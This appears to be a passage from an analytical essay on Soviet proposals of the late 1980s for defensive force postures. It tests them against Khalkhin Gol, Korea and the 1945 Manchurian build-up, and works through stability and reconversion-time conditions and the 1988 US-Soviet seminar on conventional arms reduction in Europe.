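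The fourth variant's weakness is that the defender could do little about a large breakthrough, because it would have no tank armies like those that filled the gap in the south at Kursk. Kokoshin's own historical examples add to this concern. He blamed the Allied defeat in France in May 1940 largely on the Allies' deployment in a shallow line along a very wide front, with only 15 percent of their troops in reserve. The Germans kept 31 percent in reserve and could keep reinforcing their attack. An army in the fourth variant could also hold 15 or 30 percent of its troops in reserve, but only in small units.

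The fourth variant is therefore safe only if the other side cannot make a large breakthrough. Glantz points out that this implies some agreement between the two sides about what "limited tactical capabilities" means. He thought the variant depended on the official Soviet idea of "sufficiency", meaning enough force for defense and no more, and he called its definition amorphous. An infantry company with anti-tank missiles would presumably be within the limit, but a tank regiment that its owner describes as a reserve for local counterattacks would be much harder to classify.

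### A possibility outside the four

Glantz added a fifth model that Soviet theorists had not proposed. In this "Manchurian model", an army rapidly and covertly converts a defensive posture into an offensive one. The name refers to 1945, when the Soviet Union secretly prepared an attack on the Japanese army in Manchuria. It moved almost 700,000 men over 9,000 km along the Trans-Siberian Railroad, and in less than three months it expanded its force from 40 divisions to about 100.

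This is more a warning about the other variants than a separate way to arm, because the army would look like one built for the third or fourth until shortly before the attack. Of those two, the example fits the third better. In 1945 the Soviet Union had a huge, experienced army in Europe that was no longer fighting, and it mainly had to move troops and supplies. If both alliances had already disbanded their large attacking formations, neither would have 60 spare divisions to send by rail. The more relevant case for the Soviet Union of the 1980s was a withdrawal of tank divisions from East Germany that left them intact a few hundred kilometers further east.

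### Kokoshin's wider view of offense and defense

Kokoshin's January article gives the historical theory behind the variants. He argued that over the previous 200 to 220 years offense and defense had taken turns as the stronger form of war in Europe. In the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, neither had a clear advantage, and defense sometimes prevailed. Offense was stronger in the Napoleonic Wars and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, defense was stronger in the First World War, and offense was stronger again in the Second.

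He thought the main cause was military technology, though new weapons had large effects only once armies had them in large numbers, a point he borrowed from Marshal Ogarkov. Armies used machine guns in the Boer War of 1899–1902, but too few to change how the war was fought. By the middle of the First World War, large numbers of heavy machine guns had greatly strengthened the defense, but toward the end of the war, light machine guns, which infantry could carry forward, helped the attackers.

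Kokoshin also considered the exceptions. Russia defeated Napoleon in 1812 by strategic defense, in a period when offense was generally stronger. General Aleksei Brusilov's Russian offensive of 1916 succeeded in a war that defense dominated. Kokoshin thought the exception in one period could become the rule in the next, and he treated Kursk as such an exception, a successful prepared defense in an offensive war. This is a more ambitious claim for the battle than any in the 1987 article, because it makes Kursk a possible preview of future wars.

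Kokoshin's evidence for the pattern is thin. It covers five wars, two consecutive ones both favored offense, and every period had exceptions in both directions. With hindsight, one can nearly always find an early example of whatever came later. An observer in 1943 could not have used the pattern to tell whether Kursk or the German victory over France in 1940 was the better guide to the next war. His theory better supports the claim that neither offense nor defense has a permanent advantage, which is enough to make a defensive posture worth considering.

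Kokoshin accepted Ogarkov's judgment that anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons had brought offense and defense roughly into balance in the 1980s. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, he wrote, the two sides had lost at least half their tanks and aircraft within days. But he did not expect the balance to last if the arms race continued. He thought NATO might have large numbers of long-range precision-guided weapons within five to ten years. Combined with new surveillance and automated command systems, these weapons could strike across whole countries at once, and he expected them to make the military balance less stable. Some specialists hoped electronic jamming would make them less effective. Kokoshin wanted arms limits that took account of these weapons before they arrived, which helps explain why he was looking for alternative postures in 1988.

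Kokoshin also wrote that the requirements of surprise largely contradict those of strategic stability. Officers regarded surprise as essential, so they learned to hide their preparations. But when an army hides its preparations well, its neighbor has more difficulty confirming that no attack is coming.

He thought nuclear deterrence could not serve as a model for conventional forces, because it rests on the threat of unacceptable damage in return for an attack. Building a conventional force that made the same threat credible seemed to him impossible, and absurd to try, since using it could be just as catastrophic. He proposed instead that conventional forces have mutual defensive superiority at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. The two inequalities must hold at each level, which makes six. In the fourth variant, neither side has any real offensive strength above the tactical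 level, so the four inequalities at the strategic and operational levels should hold almost automatically. In the first variant, all six depend on how well the defenses perform against forces built to break them.

Clausewitz wrote that absolute defense contradicts the idea of war. Kokoshin drew on this to conclude that if both sides adopted purely defensive forces and plans, neither could wage a large-scale war against the other. He limited this conclusion to conventional forces.

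### A sequence or a menu?

Neither summary contains a statement that Kokoshin and Larionov told the alliances to move through the variants in order. Glantz lists them "in descending order of offensiveness" but also calls them competing variations, and Bellamy and Lahnstein call them options. Both descriptions suggest alternatives to choose from, whereas Kipp's phrase "de-escalation ladder", also from 1990, suggests a sequence.

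The two readings are compatible, because a ranked list of options can also be followed as a sequence of steps. A government would have practical reasons to follow the order. It could begin moving to the second variant on its own, by changing its plans and training, while the fourth would require an agreement with the other side and a way to verify it. But nothing in either summary would prevent an alliance from going directly from the first variant to the third.

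There is only indirect evidence of which variant the two men preferred, and it concerns only Kokoshin. In January 1988 he wanted each side to have "expressly defensive forces and structures", with weapons that were no use for a surprise attack, and he wanted to limit or ban the most destabilizing conventional weapons. He also hoped for a Europe in which large-scale conventional war was impossible. Only the fourth variant fully matches that hope, so it was probably his long-term goal, though some of his more immediate proposals would also fit the third.

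Soviet military theorists seem to have settled on the third variant. Glantz writes that they considered it the most appropriate to the new official doctrine, which agrees with Bellamy and Lahnstein's judgment. Official statements were less specific. As Glantz describes it, Gorbachev's program called for enough defensive strength to absorb and repulse an enemy blow, which either the second or the third variant could provide. Glantz wanted to know whether the program was genuine and, if so, which of the two it followed. The third variant may have appealed to officers partly because it would have let the Soviet army keep many of its tank divisions, provided that they could not advance far beyond the border.

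## Do Khalkhin Gol and Korea support the third variant?

In the third variant, the counteroffensive stops at the border. Bellamy and Lahnstein quote a line from the June 1988 article in which each alliance is "capable only of routing an invading enemy formation" on the ground it defends. The words "capable only" describe a structural limit, where the army lacks the means to go further, rather than restraint in conduct, where it stops only because of an order.

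Khalkhin Gol and the Korean War, the two cases Soviet analysts cited, fully support the third variant only if the armies stopped because they could not go further.

### A border in two places

Japan had controlled Manchuria since 1931 through a puppet state, Manchukuo. Mongolia, to the west, was a Soviet ally and hosted Soviet troops. Japan and Manchukuo placed the border between them at the river Khalkhin Gol, while Mongolia and the Soviet Union placed it further east, near Nomonhan. The dry steppe between the two lines was 16 to 25 km wide, depending on the account. Bellamy and Lahnstein trace the dispute back more than 200 years, to Mongol groups competing for water for their herds. They also found that even Imperial Russian maps did not all support the Soviet claim, since a 1914 atlas implied that the border followed the river.

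Fighting began in May 1939, after Mongolian horsemen moved into the strip. Each side claimed the other fired first. On 28 May a Japanese force of about a regiment tried and failed to surround Soviet and Mongolian troops there. On 3 July a much larger Japanese force crossed the river into territory that Japan regarded as Mongolian. It lost about a third of its strength and withdrew within days. Another Japanese attack in late July also failed, leaving the Soviets with a foothold on the east bank.

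Bellamy and Lahnstein conclude that the Soviet Union used force to settle a dispute over an undefined border, which is different from repelling an invasion. The third variant does not rule out such a war, because both armies can stay within the borders their countries claim and still fight where those claims overlap. Most European borders were better defined than the Mongolian steppe, but Bellamy and Lahnstein worried in 1990 that old disputes might return as the Eastern bloc broke up. Their main example was the border between Poland and a reunified Germany.

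### An attack disguised as a defense

Georgy Zhukov, who would later advise Stalin to wait at Kursk, reached Mongolia on 5 June 1939. He proposed holding a bridgehead east of the river and counterattacking from there. Stalin approved the plan the next day. According to Bellamy and Lahnstein, the goal was already to trap the Japanese inside the border that Mongolia claimed. Zhukov therefore planned the counteroffensive after the Japanese attack of 28 May but four weeks before the Japanese crossed the river.

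The nearest Soviet railhead was about 650 km from the front. Trucks, and even the tractors that normally pulled guns, carried supplies on a five-day round trip of 1,300 to 1,400 km. By early August the Soviets could fire a shell every second during a light bombardment. After their failed attack in July, the Japanese rationed each medium gun to two or three shells a day.

Bellamy and Lahnstein put the final strengths at 65,000 Soviet and Mongolian troops against 28,000 Japanese, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, close to the 2.4 to 1 at Kursk. The Soviet advantage in armor was far greater, since Zhukov had about 500 tanks and the Japanese had withdrawn theirs after the losses of July. Glantz writes that the Soviets secretly increased their force from 35,000 to 57,000 men, a total that may leave out the Mongolians. He thinks the secrecy gave them considerable surprise as well as superior numbers, and he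 compares the build-up to the covert preparations for Manchuria in 1945.

Zhukov's staff hid the attack by pretending to prepare a defense. They brought up conspicuous amounts of timber, played the sounds of construction work, and faked the noise of tank engines so that the Japanese would get used to it. Leaflets supposedly meant for Soviet soldiers stressed defense, and the staff sent false messages in a code that the Japanese could easily break. Only one typist prepared the real orders. Some Japanese soldiers at the front sensed that an attack was coming, but their headquarters gave more weight to the signs of defensive preparations.

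This complicates any defensive posture that relies on reassuring the neighbor. An observer would expect trenches, timber and talk of defense from an army in the third variant, but here they concealed an offensive. Counting the supply trucks would have given better warning than watching the trenches.

### Encirclement and ceasefire

The Soviets attacked on 20 August, a Sunday, when many senior Japanese officers were away. Infantry attacked the center while tanks and armored cars went around both flanks, where the Japanese had put their weakest troops, the Manchukuoan cavalry. The two armored wings met on 24 August just inside the border that Mongolia claimed. Mobile forces then formed an outer ring that held off Japanese relief attempts, while an inner ring, mostly infantry, destroyed the trapped division. By 31 August its commander and about 400 survivors had escaped, and the battle was effectively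 over.

Bellamy and Lahnstein write that both armies largely respected the borders they claimed on the ground. They consider the Japanese crossing of 3 July the one clear exception, and say a Soviet tank raid on Japanese supplies near Lake Uzur Nur may have been another.

The rule did not apply in the air. Japanese aircraft bombed Soviet bases well inside Mongolia, including two raids with 160 aircraft in August. Soviet aircraft attacked Japanese reserves well beyond the Soviet-claimed border. The *Soviet Military Encyclopedia*'s map of the battle omits that strike, which suggests that its editors saw a problem. It is unclear from summaries of the third variant whether it allows such strikes. The question was more serious in 1988 than in 1939, because Kokoshin expected long-range weapons to become numerous.

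Both sides exaggerated the other's losses, as the figures that Bellamy and Lahnstein collected make plain.

| Losses | Japanese figures | Soviet figures |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel | Not given | 18,500 |
| Japanese personnel | 18,000 | 61,000 |
| Soviet aircraft | About 1,200 | 207 |
| Japanese aircraft | 149 | 660 |

The Soviets claimed 61,000 Japanese casualties, more than twice the number of troops Japan had there in August, although the claim covers the whole campaign. Japan claimed to have destroyed almost six times as many Soviet aircraft as the Soviets reported losing. Each side's count of its own aircraft losses is close to what later research found, but the Soviets undercounted their own casualties. Russian historians have since published a total of about 25,700 Soviet casualties, including the sick, while Japanese medical records show about 19,700 for Japan. The Soviets therefore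 probably had heavier losses than the Japanese, even though they had more than twice as many men and won decisively.

Japan's Kwantung Army, which garrisoned Manchuria and often ignored the government in Tokyo, wanted to keep fighting. It was preparing a counteroffensive with three fresh divisions when Tokyo ordered an end to operations on 30 August. Its generals asked for clarification. A second order, in the emperor's name, reached them on 3 September, and the Soviet and Japanese governments signed a ceasefire in Moscow on 15 September.

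### Why the Soviets stopped

Bellamy and Lahnstein accept that Soviet aims were arguably defensive at the highest level, because the Soviet Union wanted to restore the border it recognized and avoid a war on two fronts. But they find nothing defensive in the battle at the operational level. Zhukov meant to destroy the Japanese force and never considered just pushing it back. Even a history from the Soviet Academy of Sciences calls the battle the "August offensive operation".

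Their verdict counts against Soviet officials' claim that the battle was a plain case of defending a border. It is less damaging to the third variant, in which the defender is meant to rout the invader, because encirclement is a good way to do that. The reason the Soviet tanks stopped where they did is a more serious problem for the third variant.

Glantz names the threat from Hitler's Germany as a basic cause of Soviet restraint. The timing fits this explanation, since Germany was about to invade Poland when Zhukov attacked, and Stalin did not sign his pact with Hitler until 23 August. A long war in Manchuria would have tied down Soviet troops when they might be needed against Germany. The pact removed the immediate danger, but the Soviets still stopped at the border, perhaps because they already had what they wanted. On 17 September, two days after signing the ceasefire with Japan, the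 Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland, so the Red Army was evidently able to cross borders in general.

Supply limited how far Zhukov's own force could advance. Every shell had come hundreds of kilometers by truck, and Bellamy and Lahnstein doubt that the trucks could have managed this during fierce fighting or under attack. A deep advance into Manchuria in September 1939 might therefore have failed for lack of supplies. This limit came from the distance to the railway, not from the way the Soviets had designed their forces. The tanks could probably have gone another 20 or 30 km, to the area where the Japanese had kept their reserves. With time, the trucks could also have stocked a depot further forward.

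### Korea

It is clearer who invaded whom in Korea, the example Glantz was inclined to prefer. In June 1950 North Korea attacked across the 38th parallel, which had divided the peninsula since 1945, although each Korean government claimed the whole country. UN forces, mostly South Korean and American, drove the invaders back that autumn.

Under General Douglas MacArthur, UN forces continued past the 38th parallel and deep into North Korea, hoping to unify the country. Some units reached the Yalu River on the Chinese border. China then intervened in great strength and pushed them back south of Seoul. Only the middle and later stages of the war can therefore serve as an example of the third variant. The earlier advance shows that much the same army went on the offensive when its orders were different.

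By June 1951 the UN forces had retaken Seoul, defeated two large Chinese offensives and reached a line mostly a little north of the parallel. President Harry Truman's administration had by then given up on unifying Korea by force, and had told General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, not to make a general advance beyond that line without permission. The administration and its allies feared a wider war with China and perhaps the Soviet Union, which would have drawn American forces away from Europe. Truman had dismissed MacArthur in April after the general publicly challenged this policy.

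American commanders disagreed about how much further they could have gone. General James Van Fleet, who led the main UN ground force, said for years that he could have won a decisive victory that June. Ridgway wrote later that his troops could have reached the Yalu but that the gain would not have justified the casualties. The geography supports Ridgway's caution, because the peninsula widens toward China. A UN army at the Yalu would have had to hold a much longer front, far from its ports and close to the enemy's bases. It had tried to do this the previous winter and failed.

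The decision to stop in June 1951 was mainly political, since a further advance was feasible even if reaching the Yalu was doubtful. Capability mattered more after that, because Chinese and North Korean troops dug deep fortifications into the hills during the negotiations. That autumn the UN side suffered more than 3,700 casualties in a month of fighting for one position, Heartbreak Ridge. By 1952 a general offensive would have needed large reinforcements, which Washington did not want to send. Part of the restraint therefore came from the opponent's defenses, whereas the third variant requires an army to be limited by its own means.

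As at Khalkhin Gol, the air war had different boundaries. UN pilots bombed North Korea as far as the Yalu but generally had orders not to attack the Chinese air bases beyond it. Soviet pilots secretly flew from those bases, and Moscow kept them away from the front so that none would be captured. The two sides had signed no agreement on these limits.

The armistice line of July 1953 crosses the 38th parallel. South Korea gained ground in the east and lost a smaller area in the west, so the UN counteroffensive did not stop exactly at the old border either.

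### Can a limit on conduct be enough?

Khalkhin Gol and Korea are better evidence for a rule about conduct than for a claim about structure. But a defender of the third variant could reply that the rule is what matters. Even without a structural limit, governments have fought limited wars within boundaries they set themselves, and ended them by agreement. Despite their criticism, Bellamy and Lahnstein call Khalkhin Gol an exemplary limited war and a model of controlled escalation, because orders from the top on both sides ended the fighting.

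This reply is right that limits can hold, even between enemies who distrust each other and are killing each other in the thousands. But the limits at Khalkhin Gol and in Korea held partly because each government had something more important to protect elsewhere, such as the Soviet border with Germany or the American position in Europe. In a war in central Europe, both alliances would already have been fighting over what mattered most to them. Fear of nuclear war would have given them another strong reason to stop, but that fear would exist whichever variant they chose.

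Keeping the limits also required governments that could control their generals. Stalin kept Zhukov's force under direct command from Moscow, while Tokyo twice had to order the Kwantung Army to stop. In Korea, agreement came slowly. The armistice talks took two years, and American forces suffered almost half of their casualties after the talks began.

Self-imposed limits can also help the opponent. Tokyo had made clear that it did not want a larger war, so the Soviets could move units from elsewhere to Mongolia with little fear of a Japanese attack on another part of the border. Similarly, if an alliance in the third variant promised never to cross the border, an attacker could commit more of its forces to the invasion and leave fewer at home.

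For Kokoshin and Larionov's purposes, though, the main weakness of a conduct rule is that it does little to reassure a neighbor before a war. The neighbor has to plan against the tanks, supply depots and trucks that would be available if the order to halt never came.

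## When is each variant stable, and how could two sides move between them?

A pair of postures is stable if neither side could expect to win by attacking and neither would endanger itself by waiting. Mutual defensive superiority, in which each side's defense is stronger than the other's attack, would meet both conditions, so either government could wait out a crisis without having to strike first.

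Much of the credit for this idea belongs to Anders Boserup, a Danish sociologist active in Pugwash, an international scientists' movement concerned with arms control. Spencer and Johansen interviewed him in *Nonprovocative Defence* (1985), two years before the Kursk article appeared. He told them that a country with strong defenses need not match everything its opponent does. If it also has little ability to attack, the opponent need not be nervous about its every move. Both sides would then have a margin of safety and could accept a disarmament agreement that was not very well balanced. Boserup's working paper, *The strategy of non-offensive defence*, followed in 1986. The phrase "mutual defensive superiority" is in the title of his chapter in Boserup and Neild (1990), *The Foundations of Defensive Defence*. Kokoshin and Larionov have a chapter in the same book, under nearly the same title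 as their June 1988 article.

Boserup also wrote on the subject in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1988. According to a sympathetic review, Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, he argued that stability depends on an imbalance in which both sides are stronger in defense than in offense, and has little to do with parity. This wording is slightly loose, because it could mean that each side's defense should be compared with its own offense, when it should be compared with the other side's. For example, if a small country has a defense of 50 and an attack of 40, and its large neighbor has 200 and 150, both are stronger in defense, but the neighbor's attack is three times the small country's defense. For two alliances of similar size, the two comparisons give much the same answer.

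### Why equal forces can be unstable

Dietrich Fischer, who wrote a 1984 book on preventing war, gave Spencer and Johansen an example from the Middle East. In the 1960s Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, spent heavily on a bomber fleet to equal Israel's. Both fleets stood on open desert airfields, where a surprise raid could destroy them. When war seemed imminent in 1967, Israel attacked first and destroyed most of the Egyptian bombers on the ground. The war grew out of a wider crisis over Egyptian troops in Sinai and Israeli shipping, but on Fischer's account the bombers gave both sides a strong reason not to wait. Each side's air attack was stronger than the other's defense of its airfields, so both inequalities failed even though the fleets were meant to be equal.

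Leonard Sullivan reached a similar conclusion about Europe in a paper for a congressional study, printed in the General Accounting Office's *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988). He wrote that no single set of equal counts could reflect lasting parity. He wanted a "stable equilibrium" with no potential for surprise attack and little ability to invade, in which a defender could still repel an aggressor. To judge stability, he would have counted mainly equipment that was useful for an invasion and could reach combat within 10 to 30 days, including tanks stored near the front for crews who would arrive later.

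### The four variants in numbers

Suppose two sides have identical forces, with strengths given as illustrative numbers in arbitrary units. Each side's defense has a strength of 100 when it is alert, 75 if an attack surprises it, and 60 after its own attack has failed, because that attack has used up tanks, ammunition and reserves. In the Kursk posture, each side also has a counteroffensive force with a strength of 80. An attack succeeds if it is stronger than the defense it meets.

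A force of 80 fails against an alert defender and leaves the attacker with a defense of 60, which the other side's 80 can break. A side that attacked a prepared opponent would therefore lose much more than the attack itself, and this threat of punishment is the main advantage of the Kursk posture. But 80 is more than 75, so the same force could win by surprise. Both sides have this option and know that the other has it, so in a crisis each has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war.

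With a force of this size, the Kursk posture is stable only while both sides are alert, so warning time matters a lot. Suppose a surprised defense recovers from 75 to 100 at 2.5 a day, as reserves arrive and troops occupy their positions. With one day's warning it would reach 77.5 and still lose to a force of 80, but with three days' warning it would reach 82.5 and hold.

The two sides could also make their counteroffensive forces smaller. A force of 70 could still break a weakened opponent, since 70 is more than 60, but it could not win by surprise. If C is the counteroffensive force, W the weakened defense and S the surprised defense, the Kursk posture is stable even without warning when

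W < C < S.

With the values above, any force between 60 and 75 satisfies the condition. If surprise were more damaging and S fell to 50, no force would satisfy it, because any force strong enough to punish a failed attack could also win by surprise. It is hard to say whether such a range existed in Europe in the 1980s, given the dispute over how many tanks each alliance had.

In the first variant, suppose each side's attacking force is worth 110. That force can beat even an alert defense, so both inequalities fail and whichever side attacks first wins.

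In the third variant, the counteroffensive force is worth 80 on its own territory, where it can drive out an invader whose attack has failed. Deep inside the neighboring country it lacks fuel and supplies, so we can assume it is worth only 50 there, too little to break even a weakened defense. Just across the border, however, the force can still use its normal supplies and is worth its full 80, so a surprise attack could succeed there.

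In the fourth variant, let each side's small attacking units add up to 20. They cannot beat any of the three defenses, so both inequalities hold comfortably. But if the other side has kept a force of 80, it could still win with a surprise attack.

| Posture | Attacking force | Beats an alert defense (100)? | Beats a surprised defense (75)? | Beats a weakened defense (60)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First variant | 110 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
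| Second, with a large counteroffensive force | 80 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second, with a smaller one | 70 | No | No | Yes |
| Third, at home or just across the border | 80 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third, deep in enemy territory | 50 | No | No | No |
| Fourth variant | 20 | No | No | No |

The example treats each army as a single block, but a real attacker can choose where to fight. If the defender spread its strength of 100 evenly over ten sectors, the attacker could bring 80 against 10. The defender can therefore use its full 100 only if it can shift forces quickly to the threatened sector. Tank reserves do this well, as they did at Kursk, but they can also attack.

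Boserup's answer in 1985 was to move fire instead of troops. He wanted to scatter infantry and missiles over the whole country, which would also leave the enemy without large targets. The missiles would have a range of about 100 km and conventional warheads that could find tanks or aircraft. If they were spaced evenly along a straight front of 1,000 km, about a fifth could reach any given point away from the ends without moving. They could also hit targets inside the neighboring country, but Boserup argued that they would not threaten invasion unless armored forces could follow. No country had adopted such a system, and the weapons were still in development. The proposal also relied on the disputed claim that new technology favored defense, which *Dimensions of ‘Defensive Defence’*, a critical chapter in *Non-Offensive Defence*, describes as an argument that advocates "ritually employ".

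### Who moves first?

In September 1988, three months after the article on the four variants appeared, Soviet and American specialists met in Moscow to discuss force reductions in Europe. IMEMO organized the meeting with an American research group, the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies. The published account, *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe*, covers two detailed proposals and many of the practical objections to them. The participants faced the same problems that two alliances would face in moving between the four variants, though they did not organize their discussion around the variants.

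Several Americans met military advisers to the Communist Party's Central Committee later that week and suggested that the Soviet Union take some steps on its own before the official talks opened, such as publishing data on its forces, permitting surveillance flights over the border region and withdrawing some troops from the front. One Soviet participant replied that the Warsaw Pact had made unilateral gestures before but the West had not reciprocated, although he agreed that such steps "must be considered".

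Fischer was more optimistic about acting alone. He thought disarmament was safe only if it was mutual, but that either side could undertake "transarmament", a shift to purely defensive forces, without risk. In the worked example, this is true only if the side that moves first also strengthens its defense. Suppose both sides have the Kursk posture and A cuts its attacking force from 80 to 20. B no longer has to fear a surprise attack, so it has one less reason to strike first. But A's surprised defense is still 75 against B's 80, and A can no longer punish a failed attack. If A uses some of the savings to raise its alert defense to 107, its surprised defense rises in proportion to just over 80, which is barely enough.

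The order of the two changes also matters. If A cuts its attacking force first, it is exposed until the new defenses are ready. If it builds the defenses first, B sees a neighbor with the same attacking force as before and better protection against retaliation. B might reasonably suspect a planned attack, since Zhukov used defensive preparations to disguise one at Khalkhin Gol. A could make both changes in small alternating steps, which would be safer but slower.

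Boserup's 1988 article compared unilateral and negotiated action and, according to Science for Peace, showed how each could reinforce the other once the process had started. A unilateral cut can show good faith before a treaty exists, and a treaty can then limit the other side's forces too. Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988.

### Unequal forces

If one side starts with a larger attacking force, equal percentage cuts can leave the weaker side in danger. Suppose A's attacking force is 160 and B's is 80, with the same defenses as before. If both halve their attacking forces, A has 80 and can still win by surprise, but B has only 40 and cannot. A common ceiling of 70 would remove the danger to both, but A would have to give up 90 and B only 10.

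Both proposals at the seminar set common ceilings below the level of the side with fewer weapons. Jonathan Dean, who had headed the US delegation to earlier force-reduction talks, wanted to halve troops and major weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals over ten years. Starting in central Europe, each side would cut each category of weapon to 10 percent below the weaker side's level, then cut a further 10 percent every two years. Nikolai Kishilov presented IMEMO's unofficial proposal, which called for a single phase of cuts, deep near the front and smaller further away. In the zone nearest the front, offensive weapons would fall to half the weaker side's level.

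The official positions showed how lopsided such cuts could be. Using NATO's estimates, the seminar's organizers expected NATO to propose that the Warsaw Pact remove 25,000 tanks and NATO remove 800, a ratio of about 31 to 1. Soviet participants wanted the West to make real cuts from the start, and their government had offered to give up 20,000 tanks if NATO gave up 1,400 strike aircraft, or about 14 tanks per aircraft. However, Sullivan reported Soviet offers of 20 to 40 tanks per aircraft. He asked what the right ratio would be, but NATO had no accepted method for calculating it.

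The specialists could not agree on which aircraft were offensive either. The Americans said that NATO's numerical lead in the air disappeared if one counted Soviet interceptors, fighters that shoot down attacking aircraft. Some Soviet analysts wanted to leave interceptors out because they serve the defense. Others pointed out that interceptors could also support an offensive air strike or, if modified, attack targets on the ground. In terms of the example, the two sides disagreed about which weapons to count in the 100 and which in the 80.

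### Geography and allies

NATO had little room to retreat in West Germany, and its American reinforcements had to cross the Atlantic, while the Soviet Union could send troops by land. Dean therefore proposed a zone along the border between the two German states, free of the main offensive weapons for 50 km on the western side and 100 km on the eastern side. IMEMO wanted 100 km on both sides and would have removed fewer types of weapon. Soviet analysts argued that NATO had already compensated for its lack of depth, for example by giving naval aircraft missions over land.

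A Soviet participant noted that such a zone, if it reached 150 km east of the border, would require an almost complete Soviet withdrawal from East Germany. It would give defenders only 24 more hours of warning. In the worked example, one extra day raises a surprised defense from 75 to 77.5, which is not enough against a force of 80. Many participants thought the zones would be more useful for building trust than for preventing a surprise attack.

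Another Soviet idea was a zone with fewer tanks. Divisions near the border would lose several tank battalions, and both sides would withdraw bridging equipment and supplies of ammunition, fuel and spare parts. This idea came closest of any at the seminar to the third variant, because it would have limited how far an army could advance. It might also have been easier to negotiate, since the divisions themselves could stay.

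Allies complicate the calculation because a government cannot be sure they will fight. Sullivan expected the West to assume that the Soviet Union's allies would cooperate fully in a war, whether or not they would. If A's attacking force of 80 includes 30 from reluctant allies, A's generals might count on only 50, but a cautious B would plan against 80. The same uncertainty weakens a defense. If A's alert defense of 100 includes 30 from an ally that leaves the alliance, A has only 70, and B's force of 80 could win without surprise.

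A ceiling for a whole alliance is also a poor guide to what its strongest member could do alone. NATO was likely to propose that no country hold more than 30 percent of the tanks in Europe. With a limit of 20,000 tanks for each alliance, the Soviet Union could have kept no more than 12,000 under that rule.

### Stopping halfway

A Soviet official at the meeting with the Central Committee's advisers described a path in three steps. The two sides would first remove the largest inequalities and both make some substantial cuts. They would then reduce their forces to about half of existing levels, and finally cut further until neither had much ability to attack. The last step matches the fourth variant.

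An agreement that stopped after the halving might not be stable. If both sides in the Kursk posture cut everything by half, each has a defense worth 50 when alert and 37.5 when surprised, so the other's attacking force of 40 would still succeed in a surprise attack. A war would involve fewer weapons, but each side would have as much reason to strike first as before. The halved defenses might be even weaker, because a long border needs a minimum number of troops. Some Western strategists already opposed any cuts in NATO's ground forces for this reason.

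Stability requires changing the mix of forces along with their size. Alexei Arbatov, who headed IMEMO's disarmament department, said in his summary of the seminar that reductions should come with "some defensive restructuring". He also said the two sides needed a more precise, shared understanding of the difference between offense and defense. Without that understanding, they would have found it hard to restructure much.

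Dean's plan offered some protection if the process broke down. If one side refused to continue after the second round of cuts, both would hold equal numbers in each category, and neither would have given up its weapons ahead of the other. But a ten-year plan also gives governments many chances to stop. The Soviet advisers were reluctant to divide their three steps further and did not want the removal of inequalities to be a separate stage before mutual cuts. They may have feared that the West would accept the Soviet cuts and then lose interest. A single large step avoids that problem but requires more trust at the start.

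### Reversal: the case of Manchuria

Even a completed agreement could fail if one side later rebuilt its attacking force. This is the danger in Glantz's "Manchurian model", named after the secret Soviet build-up in 1945 from about 40 divisions to about 100 in under three months.

The figure of 100 divisions may be too high or may include smaller units, since other histories commonly put the attacking Soviet force at between 80 and 90. If the almost 700,000 men who came by rail from Europe had to fill 60 extra divisions, there would have been fewer than 12,000 men for each, including supporting artillery and supply troops, so some of the new divisions may have drawn on soldiers already in the Far East. Even on the lower counts, the force roughly doubled.

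In Europe, continuous fighting had helped hide Soviet preparations. In the Far East there was no fighting, so the Soviets had to conceal their intention to attack as well as the place, scale and form of the offensive. Diplomacy helped calm Japanese suspicions. Japanese intelligence noticed the heavy rail traffic but misjudged when the attack would come. The Soviets attacked on 9 August and had achieved most of their objectives by 15 August.

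Inspectors would have made this much harder to hide. Dean proposed 400 to 500 inspections a year for each alliance in the first phase. He also wanted permanent observers at ports, airfields, border crossings and other places large forces would have to pass through. But the troops of 1945 came from another continent, and an agreement limited to the area from the Atlantic to the Urals would not cover Soviet forces east of the Urals or most American forces at home. Randall Forsberg, who led the American delegation, wanted data on each side's forces worldwide, including reserves. She argued that without this data the talks could produce only regional withdrawals, and fears of a long mobilization might even increase. Others thought global data would take too long to compile and wanted to deal with surprise attack first.

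Equipment posed a similar problem, because an army that only moved its withdrawn tanks to the rear could bring them back in a crisis. Many participants preferred to destroy the tanks. The alternatives were to move them back to the United States or beyond the Urals, or to partly dismantle them and store them under guard. Factories inside the zones would also keep making weapons for use elsewhere, which a government could divert at short notice. The participants discussed reporting production figures, storing new weapons under guard near the factories and declaring where each major system was going.

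### Reconversion time

Reconversion time is how long a side needs to make a defensive posture offensive again. It is measured from the government's decision to reverse course, rather than from the first visible movement, because early preparations may be secret. It ends when the side's forces can carry out the kind of attack the posture was supposed to rule out.

Science for Peace used a version of this idea against Stephen Flanagan of the US National Defense University. He had accepted that non-offensive defense might suit the Soviet leadership of the time but worried that a later one might return to the old ways. The reviewer answered that the Soviet Union would surely take longer to rebuild its offensive forces than NATO would take to adjust its defenses. This is a reasonable reply, but the review gives no figures, and it leaves out the time NATO would need to notice. If R is the reconversion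 time, N the time until the opponent notices and decides to act, and P the time it then needs to prepare its defense, the opponent is safe when

R > N + P.

Suppose reconversion takes 90 days and the opponent needs 45 days to prepare. If the opponent notices the reconversion and decides to respond within 30 days, it will be ready 15 days early. If concealment or political hesitation delays the decision to day 60, it will be ready 15 days late. This can happen even when the preparations are partly visible, as it did to the Japanese in 1945.

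The description of any posture, including that of an AI program, should include reconversion time, because two forces that look the same today can differ greatly in how soon they could attack. Two armies in the fourth variant could each have an attacking force of 20, but one might have melted down its old tanks while the other stored them beyond the Urals and kept the crews as reservists. The first would need years to build new tanks and train new crews, while the second might need only weeks or months. An army in the second variant has almost no reconversion time, since its counteroffensive force could already attack. In the third variant, reconversion time depends mainly on how quickly the army could bring back fuel, bridging equipment and trucks.

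An opponent can also protect itself by preparing faster, which reduces P. Sullivan wanted arms agreements to encourage better non-threatening defenses and to let each side mobilize extra defensive forces as a safeguard against cheating. Reserve anti-tank infantry and stocks of mines would reduce the time a defender needs to prepare without adding much to its ability to invade, but reserve tank divisions would also shorten the defender's reconversion time.

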